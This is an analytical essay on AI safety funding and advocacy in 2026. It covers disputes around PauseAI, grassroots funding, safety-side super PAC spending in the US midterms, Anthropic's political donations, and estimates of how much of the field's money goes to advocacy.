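The same discussion included a bitter argument about PauseAI US. Elmore publicly condemns people who work for AI companies, and a critic accused her of cruel personal attacks on people in AI safety, including the critic. The critic refused to donate to PauseAI US while Elmore was associated with it, or to the international federation while it kept the same name and said so little about the groups' shared history. An employee of PauseAI US replied that people who join AI companies otherwise hear mostly praise, and that there is value in confronting them with the moral case against their work.

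Another reader looked through Elmore's posts, liked many of them and considered donating. This reader wanted to support groups that would not soon be "inundated with Anthropic money", and thought PauseAI US was a good fit because of Elmore's views about working at Anthropic. Her bluntness can attract donors as well as repel them, but it is still a problem for a movement that depends on expert support, since some of the people it offends are potential allies.

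Volunteers are also hard to supervise, so PauseAI requires each national group to accept a charter, a code of conduct and common public positions. The central organisation can withdraw a group's right to use the name, and it handles important press requests itself. When it published the appeal, it was still working to take full control of the chapters' web domains and social media accounts. These rules should help with a chapter that misbehaves, but they offer little protection from a separate organisation with almost the same name. One reader told PauseAI that the two organisations would share a reputation whatever their legal status.

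At Humans in Control, paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who then build their own teams. *Announcing Humans in Control* (2026) acknowledges that volunteers might campaign for policies that don't address the risks the group cares about, and says training, volunteer agreements and clear messages should limit this. A funder would most want to know whether teams will keep going without close attention from staff, and the paper says it is too early to know.

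Someone who attended the London march complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction at all. Levin had worried about the opposite problem, that pause campaigners would overstate the danger. The attendee supported PauseAI and was considering a donation, but also disputed its report that people who came to the march because of AI's present harms had "converged" on the demand for a pause at the assembly afterwards. According to the attendee, nobody there seemed to have changed their mind, and the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march began.

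A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. He said the chapter always brings conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction. In its second international campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", PauseAI likewise starts with employment and tries to lead people towards the larger danger. This approach is harder for a grassroots group than for FLI, which uses it in advertisements, because people who join over jobs or data centres can change what the group stands for.

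PauseAI accepted that its demand was simpler than its real aim, which is to prevent a catastrophe by whatever means work best. It argued that a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a hedged list of policies. A clear demand also makes it easier to notice when politicians or companies try to divert the movement.

Another reader raised a concern from a private group chat that somebody else would take over a mass movement and use it to entrench AI companies or leave China alone in the lead. The example given was the Interstate Commerce Commission, the American railway regulator, which critics say the railways captured. Others replied that the example applied to regulation in general, whoever asks for it. Quiet negotiation may be somewhat harder to hijack than a public campaign, but it does nothing to prevent capture once the regulator exists.

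Some people in AI safety distrust the public more generally. Katja Grace wrote in November, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), that some of them seemed to see the public as a "kind of wild and crazy god" that would be dangerous to wake. She disagreed and thought that regulating AI too much would do tiny damage compared with regulating it too little, and that badly designed rules would mostly slow it down. If she is right, uncertainty about whether a campaign would help or harm is a weak reason to refuse money to a group that campaigns for a pause. Her argument is weaker if a campaign slows careful companies and leaves reckless ones alone, which is why PauseAI asks for a treaty that binds everyone.

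One reader thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated because the federation does not operate in the United States or China, where companies are building the most advanced AI. The reader guessed that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if American policymakers proposed it than if Australian ones did, but admitted having no evidence for the number. If the guess is right, a campaign in Australia would have to be three times as effective per dollar at persuading its own government to be as good an investment as an American one. That is possible because few people lobby Australian politicians about AI, but being outside the United States is still a disadvantage. PauseAI's supporters replied that countries with good relations with both powers could propose a treaty without appearing to surrender to either.

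A funder may also reject a group because it has better options. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that SFF had received even more high-quality applications in 2025 than the year before, and that many applicants were growing beyond its ability to support them. A rejection in a round like that is weak evidence of a funder's opinion of protest.

### Whether poverty makes groups timid

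Gates thinks underfunding itself makes these groups less effective. A group that is always close to running out of money can develop a "scarcity mindset" and hold back when it ought to be ambitious. Funders then see modest results and conclude that grassroots work doesn't achieve much.

A shortage of money plausibly holds grassroots groups back, and PauseAI's plan to hire a fundraiser so that it is "never again one grant away from closing" suggests how much attention a group can spend on staying open. But PauseAI also held protests, ran international campaigns and opened new chapters on a very small budget, so lack of money did not make it especially timid. If a group's poor results might be due to lack of money, funders can hardly count its record against it, and they have little else to judge it by. Funders could test this by giving a few groups secure funding for two years and seeing whether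 they keep volunteers and win over politicians. PauseAI has only recently begun to collect the necessary data. Until it introduced a tool for emailing representatives, it could not count how many people took part in its campaigns.

### Evidence from other movements

PauseAI draws heavily on research about earlier social movements. One of its main examples is sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that sent volunteers to Mississippi to register Black voters. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their organising experience, and less in how strongly they believed. PauseAI concludes that it should recruit through friends and train organisers who can train others, instead of relying on videos and advertisements.

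That is a reasonable conclusion about recruiting people for demanding work. The study compared people who had already applied, so it is weaker evidence about how to interest strangers in AI, and no evidence about whether a large AI movement would get the laws it wanted. The civil rights movement also fought an injustice that its members could see and that many of them suffered. da Rui and Fournes acknowledged that much of the public may still see AI risk as an abstract cause for the sake of future generations, and expected the movement to grow faster once people felt personally threatened.

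They also cited the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that politicians notice a movement when it appears worthy, united, numerous and committed. On this view, even clumsy letters can be useful in large numbers, because they show that many voters care. An AI group can use the four qualities as a checklist, but it would be easy to find movements that had them all and still lost. Writers on protest also tend to study famous campaigns, so a funder who reads their work will learn less about campaigns that collapsed.

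Some evidence suggests that governments can restrict a technology without much public pressure. PauseAI admitted that countries had agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong popular movement behind them. It thought AI was different because companies and governments have so much more to gain by continuing. The CeSIA reader cited a more recent case, the American government's ban on Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, which had no visible public campaign behind it. Fournes conceded the point but still thought policymakers would need public pressure to agree to a lasting international pause, because another government can quickly undo a measure adopted overnight without public support.

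Jon Warnow, executive director of Humans in Control since August, co-founded the climate group 350.org and helped organise the People's Climate March. His experience is useful to Humans in Control, which wants to build chapters in the states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries. But climate change also became one of the most partisan issues in American politics, and cautious AI safety funders want to keep AI safety from becoming partisan too.

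The forum writer garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, thought funders worried too much about polarization. He pointed out that Donald Trump had backed down on tariffs under fierce partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders opposed Flock surveillance cameras, many right-wing social media users insulted him but agreed with him. In garrison's view, a politician who takes up a popular cause gains from it without making the cause less popular. His examples are recent and few, and they concern policies that already affected people. He thought voters now cared enough about AI regulation for it to work the same way, but Wiblin, writing five days earlier, thought it was not yet a high enough priority for them.

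### How neglected grassroots work is

Some groups that organise citizens have raised substantial funding. *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors* reports that FLI gave Encode a "fairly large" grant. SFF recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025, nearly as much as PauseAI spent in three years. Fournes said that ControlAI, which relies more on professional lobbying, had a budget about ten times PauseAI's. Funders therefore seem more willing to pay for campaigns run by professionals than for a volunteer federation with "pause" in its name.

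Individual donors have sometimes been more receptive. *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) favored advocacy for rules to pause or slow AI, for much the same reason as MIRI. But small donors rarely give enough to pay for staff, and Humans in Control wants large multi-year commitments as well as small monthly gifts. It accepts money from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. This rule protects its independence but excludes some very rich potential donors.

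Large gifts can also make a grassroots group look less genuine. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses Humans First, a populist-style group, of being a fake grassroots movement that AI safety donors created to influence conservatives. Dossier is openly hostile to effective altruism, and its accusation should not be taken as established. If it were right about the donors, Humans First would be evidence against the claim that funders neglect grassroots work. Either way, funders and grassroots groups have reason to be cautious, because a group that is supposed to draw its strength from ordinary citizens can lose credibility when one foundation provides most of its money.

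Gates's comparison with the rest of the field is harder to dispute. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes a "flood" of new funding that year. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that AI safety groups had become a major source of election money by October. A large gift to a grassroots group in late 2026 could still come to light. Whether grassroots work is the most underfunded part of AI safety also depends on how much good it does, which neither Gates nor PauseAI has measured. They make a stronger case for a trial than for a very large increase in funding. PauseAI's middle plan, at about $1 million a year, would cost less than the Center for AI Policy needed to stay open.

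## AI safety donors in the 2026 US elections

Election spending in 2026 is the most public use of AI safety money so far. In the first half of the year, a network of political committees that favours AI safety rules spent about $15 million on one candidate in a Democratic primary in New York, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The candidate lost. The $15 million was about 25 times what the PauseAI federation had spent in three years, and would have kept the Center for AI Policy open for nine years. By November's midterm elections, committees on the safety side had spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million on the industry's side, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*.

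### What the donors were reacting to

Most of these donors were responding to Leading the Future, a super PAC that launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

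Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections for the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method. A super PAC collects a huge sum, uses it to punish candidates who want regulation, and gives money to friendly candidates in both parties. If it works, politicians who have seen a colleague lose this way will keep quiet without anyone having to spend money against them.

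Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, did not want that to happen again with AI. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), he said he decided to step in because politicians might feel unable to say anything against such a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity". Other donors gave the same reason, saying they cared less about parties or particular policies than about industry money silencing candidates.

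This aim was defensive. The donors only had to show politicians that there was money on the other side too, and they could do that without explaining AI risk to voters.

### Which donors the public can see

A super PAC must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A 501(c)(4) does not have to name its donors, and it can give money to a super PAC, whose report then shows only the nonprofit's name. Critics such as Campaign Legal Center, in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), call this "dark money". Donations to super PACs can also become public late. Hashim and Irwin pointed out that Building the Future, an ally of Leading the Future, reported no donations up to 30 September but spent $400,000 on a Senate race soon afterwards.

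The largest safety network consists of the 501(c)(4) Public First Action and three super PACs. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation runs the Democratic super PAC. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, runs the Republican one, according to Citation Needed's tracker. Two newer groups have different origins. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI company employees and on unions of teachers and professors, and two Democratic operatives lead Tomorrow Together. The transfers in the table come from the FEC filings that Koltai (2026) examined in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*.

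| Group | Led by | Known money |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action, 501(c)(4) | Brad Carson, co-founder | $40M from Anthropic; other donors undisclosed |
| Public First PAC, both parties | | $1M from Public First Action, plus gifts from individuals |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Democrats | Brad Carson | $15.4M from Public First Action; $4M from Public First PAC |
| Defending Our Values PAC, for Republicans | Chris Stewart | $7.9M from Public First Action; $0.3M from Public First PAC |
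| Guardrails Alliance, super PAC and 501(c)(4) | Shaunna Thomas | $11.7M raised |
| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy | $4M in announced spending |

Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, is behind a smaller group called You Can Push Back. Another smaller group, Dream NYC, supported the New York candidate and received donations from staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that a government accountability group said Dream NYC's ties to his campaign were close enough to raise concerns about illegal coordination.

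In mid-October Curi reported a higher total for the safety side, $48 million, which includes donations from individuals, some of them researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research. Gage counted only what the committees had reported spending independently of candidates. A last round of FEC reports was not due until 3 December.

### Anthropic's money and everyone else's

Anthropic's money probably did not pay for Public First's election advertisements, although press accounts often call the network Anthropic-funded. The company gave Public First Action $20 million in February and, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026), another $20 million in July. It said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, and that vast resources had gone to groups opposed to regulation (WYSU, 2026). Sledge notes that Anthropic stipulated that the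 money could not go to elections. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the first gift as restricted to education and public awareness.

Public First Action nevertheless passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs (1 + 15.4 + 7.9). If it respected Anthropic's condition, all of that came from other donors, whose names are not public. Transformer made the same calculation earlier in the year and got at least $5.5 million, so the undisclosed amount has since more than quadrupled. The group had other money to draw on, since Anthropic had given only $20 million of the $80 million the group reported raising by June.

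The condition also restricts less than it seems to. Public First Action has to pay for polling, events and educational work anyway, so every dollar Anthropic puts toward those costs frees a dollar from another donor for the super PACs. Anthropic's gift may therefore have made more election advertising possible, even though Anthropic can truthfully say that it has not paid for any.

Anthropic's employees made personal donations, which are publicly disclosed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. He and five colleagues gave more than $2.2 million in total, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Their total is less than a tenth of the amount from undisclosed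 donors. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Peter Lofgren, a researcher there, were early donors to the network's super PACs.

Some political donations from Anthropic employees are not AI safety money. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, links the donation to the company's attempts to win favour with the Trump administration. Brown had given little before, and nothing to Republicans.

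The largest individual donor outside the company whom Transformer could name was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. He said he wanted to counteract as much of the industry's political spending as he could. He thought it "pretty standard" for a nonprofit to keep other donors' names private. That is standard in Washington, but Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Its opponent, Leading the Future, was more open about its election money and names its donors, although it too supports a 501(c)(4) that does not.

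The two camps can look alike to outsiders. The Campaign Legal Center counted Anthropic with OpenAI, Andreessen and others when it calculated that AI companies and their backers had given over $180 million to political groups. Citation Needed mentions critics who suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its own business. A donor can want both safer AI and a commercial advantage, and nobody can check how many donors have both motives while most of their names are hidden.

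### The funders who stayed out

The field's older funders do not appear in the lists of disclosed donors. The law bars Good Ventures, as a private foundation, and MIRI, as a 501(c)(3), from supporting candidates, which is enough to explain their absence. Curi mentions Coefficient Giving only as a funder of AI safety groups in general. Coefficient Giving's closest link to the elections is its 2024 funding of Carson's other group, Americans for Responsible Innovation.

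Moskovitz and Tuna could give their own money. Tallinn probably cannot, since he is Estonian and American law bars foreign citizens from election spending unless they are permanent residents. None of the three has publicly explained staying out of the elections. No large AI safety philanthropist has openly paid for election campaigns, though Moskovitz or Tuna could have given anonymously through Public First Action. The people who have openly paid are mostly company employees, researchers and a few investors.

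### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns from the two networks and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Viewers of those advertisements could not have told which network wanted to regulate it. In Texas, Defending Our Values presented the Republican Carlos De La Cruz as a Trump supporter, while Jobs and Democracy presented the Democrat Colin Allred as a Trump opponent. Leading the Future did the same, praising a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

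According to *I built a nonpartisan tracker*, most of the advertising is about health care, the cost of living and corruption. ArcaMax reported that an advertisement from one of the networks praised Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs.

Running advertisements about issues other than AI is a sensible way to win seats. Voters support AI regulation but care more about their household bills, and a candidate who wins with a network's help will remember it whatever the advertisement was about. But these advertisements are not AI risk communication, because viewers learn nothing about AI from them. Members of the old AI safety community used to explain their worries to officials in private. In 2026 they spent millions of dollars on television and online video, but donors, committees and candidates still discussed those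 worries mostly among themselves.

The candidates themselves also said more about AI. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democratic campaigns or their allies advertised about holding technology companies to account. They spent an estimated $60 million on these advertisements. The group had found only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and writes openly as an ally of the Democrats, so it has reason to make the trend look strong, but this is unlikely to account for such a large increase.

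The most common theme connected technology companies and data centres with the cost of living or with corruption in Washington. Some candidates talked about protecting children, about AI being used to deny people health coverage, or about pausing the construction of data centres. Other themes included warnings about AI's dangers and criticism of super PAC money. In North Carolina, an advertisement attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support.

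Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are closer to these campaigns than to MIRI. Gage calls them populists, who think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself, and Guardrails says its goal is to make AI money politically toxic. This message is about companies, so a group can deliver it without believing that AI might kill anyone.

At least one major candidate did talk about catastrophe. Hashim and Irwin reported that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and described the issue as "the existential crisis of our time". His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, lost even though a group friendly to the AI industry spent about $1 million to help him. The result suggests that a candidate can take this position in a competitive state and still win, though it does not show that voters wanted a ban.

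### The objection that elections make AI safety partisan

Levin and other cautious grantmakers had wanted AI safety to stay fairly bipartisan, and taking sides in elections could easily undermine that. Public First responded by supporting both parties. Around July, Citation Needed showed 75% of the network's spending going to support Democrats and 23% to support Republicans. Most of the Democratic money went to the New York primary, where all the candidates were Democrats. Without that race, the network had by then spent more on Republicans. Individual donors also argued for supporting both parties, and Eliosoff gave to candidates of both who seemed open to taking the risks seriously.

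By contrast, Thomas, the executive director of Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Republican leaders and the Trump administration were on the other side of most Americans on AI, and that it was important for Democrats to step in "boldly". If they do, AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, which is what the cautious funders feared. But in October the group began a campaign against industry-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts, as Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. Some Democrats complained that this could help elect Republicans who were less inclined to regulate AI.

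Supporting both parties has also drawn criticism. A reader of Transformer's article on undisclosed donors complained that Public First Action was funding Trump loyalists with no real commitment to AI safety against more moderate Republicans, and annoying possible allies on the left by taking sides in contentious primaries. The first complaint is more serious, because a network that praises a candidate for loyalty to Trump helps elect someone with a strong reason to follow Trump on AI, whatever the candidate has promised in private.

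Leading the Future argued that any AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. It has an interest in saying so, since broad coalitions usually produce weaker laws, but it was right about the 60 votes. Neither network could settle the matter, because voters changed the balance of the parties so much.

### What the results can show

Results in 2026 followed party more closely than AI money. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. In the races that Gage lists, all four Democrats supported by Public First won and four of its five Republicans lost. The fifth, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, won, but Public First can claim little credit because the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

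The more aggressive groups have a better record on paper. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so ten candidates lost in total, nine of them Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. By mid-October, Guardrails had spent only $1.2 million against candidates supported by Leading the Future. Husted lost even though the cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million to keep his opponent out of the Senate, so much larger forces than either group were clearly affecting the Ohio race. The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so the national swing cannot explain his defeat, but one race is not enough to show that Guardrails caused it.

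White's analysis of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, is a good reason to distrust win records in general. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%, but it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the autumn, and it lost the three competitive general-election races it entered. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by cryptocurrency or AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, though most of that money came from cryptocurrency.

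The New York primary is a fairer test, because party cannot explain the result and both sides spent heavily. Alex Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, though Sledge counted $21.3 million for the two networks together. Bores finished second, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future a nominee who opposed regulation.

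The donors mainly wanted to stop politicians from fearing the industry's money, and the evidence that this worked is somewhat stronger. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted, and an adviser to the investor Ron Conway said that Conway regretted having given. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Safety groups can claim some credit, since they made the industry's money less frightening. But the staff revolt, a series of incidents with misbehaving AI systems and the unpopularity of data centres also contributed.

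It is also unclear how much voters were thinking about AI safety. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, and data centres have visible local effects. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thought that AI had not decided votes outside certain local races.

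Hashim expected the result to matter greatly for AI law. With as many as 56 seats in the Senate, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and members of Congress would be less afraid of the AI industry. He predicted a law early in 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models, which is close to what the Center for AI Policy had asked for. If Congress passes such a law, that won't show that the donors' $44 million made the difference, because a Democratic majority of that size might have passed it anyway.

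## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Across the seven cases, the election donors spent the most on reaching the public but told the public the least about AI risk. Among the others, some groups changed their message without much new money, and some funders spent more without explaining why. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) count as one case because Jaan Tallinn is involved in both, but they behave differently enough to need separate rows.

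| Case | Money for public work or advocacy | Staff | Message | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $5.5M in known communications grants; total 2026 budget about $1B | One communications grantmaker since June 2026 | Wants officials and the public to understand AI better; leaves blunt warnings to others | Public database with large gaps |
| MIRI | About 40% of its 2026 budget | About seven communicators by late 2025, up from two | AI will kill everyone unless governments halt it | Blunt about the danger, vague about its own projects |
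| Center for AI Policy (CAIP) | $1.6M a year near the end, then nothing | Ten at its peak | Catastrophe, with mandatory audits as the remedy | Published its bill and a rejection letter; kept congressional partners private |
| 80,000 Hours | About $334,000 for its first two films | A small film team in a staff of 50 | Extinction, argued in full since March 2026 | Published costs and views; has no measure of impact |
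| SFF | 18% of its 2025 round | Several public communicators among its advisers | Leaves it to grantees | Lists every grant by track; some advisers anonymous |
| FLI | $1.9M on media in 2024; up to $8M for one campaign in 2026 | More than 35 in all; communications share unpublished | A ban on superintelligence in statements; jobs and children on television | Accounts in broad categories; names its main donor |
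| Grassroots groups | Less than $600,000 in three years for the PauseAI federation | Mostly volunteers | A pause, often introduced through jobs | PauseAI gives total spending but no donor list |
| Election donors | $44.4M by November 2026 | Former members of Congress and party operatives | Mostly health care, prices and corruption | Super PAC donors public, nonprofit donors hidden |

### Money, message and openness

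The groups that changed most could fund the change themselves. MIRI had about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022, shortly before it shifted to warning the public, and FLI had an endowment from Vitalik Buterin. CAIP also spoke openly about catastrophe, but it had no such reserves and closed when its donors stopped giving. But independent money only removes an obstacle. FLI had its endowment for nearly five years before it launched its television campaign.

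What a group says seems to depend partly on how it gets its audience. People choose to buy a book or click on a film about superintelligence, so MIRI and 80,000 Hours can talk about extinction from the start. A television advertisement interrupts people who wanted to watch something else, and FLI and the election committees focused theirs on more familiar worries. ControlAI took an approach between these two by sponsoring established YouTube channels. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. One such collaboration had a title offering a trick that could stop AI from killing the viewer. Total spending on communications is therefore a poor measure of how many people have heard that AI might kill them.

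Many of the new staff came from outside AI safety. Coefficient Giving hired a communications grantmaker from climate philanthropy, 80,000 Hours hired a producer from the film industry, and Humans in Control hired a climate organiser. Under the fidelity model, careful explanation had taken priority over reach, but these employers wanted people who already knew how to find an audience and could learn about AI later. The number of hires is small, and Coefficient Giving's more senior appointment of 2026, Caleb Watney, was for dealing with officials. He oversees its American AI policy work and government relations, according to a Coefficient Giving newsletter.

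Openness improved least. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI came without published reasons, Coefficient Giving's database still omitted a $160 million grant months after the funder announced it, and Public First Action passed more than $24 million to super PACs without naming the donors. These gaps make it hard to answer even simple questions about the field, such as what share of its money goes to advocacy.

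### The one estimate of advocacy's share

Tristan Williams, the former CAIP research fellow, gives the only available estimate of how much AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy, the kind of lobbying that 501(c)(4) groups do. It appears in an appendix to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, his 2025 account of CAIP's closure. From published grants, he judged that the share was less than 2%. He raised that figure because funders do not publish every grant, and some say they might leave out political advocacy. He was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%.

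Someone familiar with the funding, whom Williams does not name, thought 1% to 10% more likely and offered 2.5% as a best guess. Williams put total AI safety spending at about $800 million a year, with a range of $400 million to $2 billion. The central estimate is therefore 0.025 × $800 million = $20 million a year. It moves a long way within his ranges:

| Share for advocacy | If the total is $400M | If the total is $800M | If the total is $2B |
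|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4M | $8M | $20M |
| 2.5% | $10M | $20M | $50M |
| 5% | $20M | $40M | $100M |
| 15% | $60M | $120M | $300M |

The figures for the whole field's annual spending range from $4 million to $300 million, a factor of 75. The lowest would have paid for about two and a half organizations of CAIP's size. If the highest is right, advocacy was well funded, and CAIP's failure to raise $1.6 million can be attributed much more to CAIP itself.

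The estimate also depends on the definition used. Williams expected a higher and messier figure if he included people who argue for policies without lobbying for them, but he did not estimate it. If the broader share were between 5% and 15% of an $800 million total, it would come to $40 million to $120 million, or two to six times the central estimate. That would still exclude videos and books that explain the danger without urging a policy.

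Known grants fall far short of $20 million. Open Philanthropy's grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its charitable arm were worth $3 million a year, and SFF's 2025 grants to the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode and the Secure AI Project add about $1.7 million. These are only the clearest examples, but if they make up most of what funders have published, either roughly three-quarters of the $20 million came from unpublished grants and individual donors, or the estimate is too high. The total used for the estimate may also be too high, since Manifund's figures for 2025 add up to about $560 million, and 2.5% of that is $14 million.

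Funding has grown greatly since then. The amounts that Manifund expected for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, so advocacy would need around $45 million to keep a 2.5% share. Public First Action alone reported raising $80 million by June. If that money is added to the total, it makes up about 4%, before counting any other advocacy group, so the share has probably risen. But Public First Action's money came from Anthropic and mostly unnamed donors, and much of it went into elections. Coefficient Giving's largest announced grants of 2026 went to research, so advocacy's share of the older funders' money may have fallen.

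Some new communications money would not appear in the estimate. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. The $10 million is nearly 13 times what SFF recommended for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in 2025, but none of it is for lobbying.

### A critic's map of nearly $3 billion

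Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology culture and a critic of the field, has produced a much larger number. Fortune (2025) reported in November that she had documented hundreds of groups favouring strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and calculated that these donors had given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Her October 2026 map put the funding at nearly $3 billion.

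Totals like this cover several years and all kinds of work, including mathematics, experiments on AI models, scholarships, policy papers and public persuasion. A group that supports a moratorium may spend most of its budget on research, as MIRI did for two decades. We can't calculate how much of the $3 billion went to communications without knowing how each recipient used its money, and many recipients don't publish that.

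The total is believable. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic chapter by Campos and Schiff, puts Open Philanthropy's grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. Adding Open Philanthropy's commitments of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and an expected $1 billion for 2026 gives about $1.85 billion from one funder. Weiss-Blatt is also right that a few donors supply most of the money. But with research budgets growing this fast, one would expect the map to roughly triple in a year even if spending on advertising did not rise.

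### Why funders held back

Neither number explains why the older funders spent so little on public work. At least six possible reasons each fit some of the evidence, and several could apply to the same funder.

The evidence that the old taboo on publicity survived is mixed. Green-Lowe found advocacy groups in Washington that tried to look like ordinary think tanks, and Coefficient Giving declined to comment for The Philadelphia Inquirer's article on the recruitment of video creators. But SFF and FLI openly funded public work, and Muehlhauser wanted people who believed the starkest warnings to repeat them loudly. A funder with a taboo should also refuse careful, experienced campaigners as readily as clumsy ones. The closest test of this is Soren Messner-Zidell's communications project. Open Philanthropy rejected it despite his long experience, which fits a taboo, but it first negotiated with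 him for weeks, which a funder with a taboo would be unlikely to do.

Williams came to favour the explanation that funders set a very high bar for quality. This fits Open Philanthropy's decision to support ARI, which was led by a former congressman, but not CAIP. It explains less well why Messner-Zidell was rejected, unless his plan had faults that nobody has described. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation, so it does not always require an organisation to prove itself first. If quality is the obstacle, funders should be able to describe an application that would succeed, and groups that improve should start getting money. Campos and Schiff give a reason to doubt that anyone could check this. Environmental campaigners can measure carbon dioxide or water quality, but a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe has no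 comparable measure of success.

Tax law limits lobbying. Williams estimated that about 38% of American giving comes through foundations, donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money for future charitable gifts) and company matching programmes, which often cannot support 501(c)(4) groups. The law made CAIP's position harder, but Open Philanthropy still supported ARI, and SFF supported several lobbying groups. The law also cannot explain why Coefficient Giving's known spending on communications is small, since ordinary charities can produce books and videos. Gates likewise says that grassroots groups have lacked money both as charities and as lobbying groups.

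Concern for a donor's reputation best explains some of the refusals. Good Ventures did not want to fund certain conservative policy work even though Open Philanthropy's staff thought it valuable, and garrison described a continuing worry that funding partisan groups would alienate the other side. The main evidence against this explanation is Moskovitz's gift to MIRI, since few groups are more controversial and he let MIRI name him. He may be more willing to risk his own name than a foundation's. A donor who worries mainly about reputation will want someone else to fund the same project, or will fund it anonymously, while a donor who thinks the project is bad won't want anyone to fund it. Muehlhauser's team recommended conservative work to other donors, so they clearly did not think all such work was bad.

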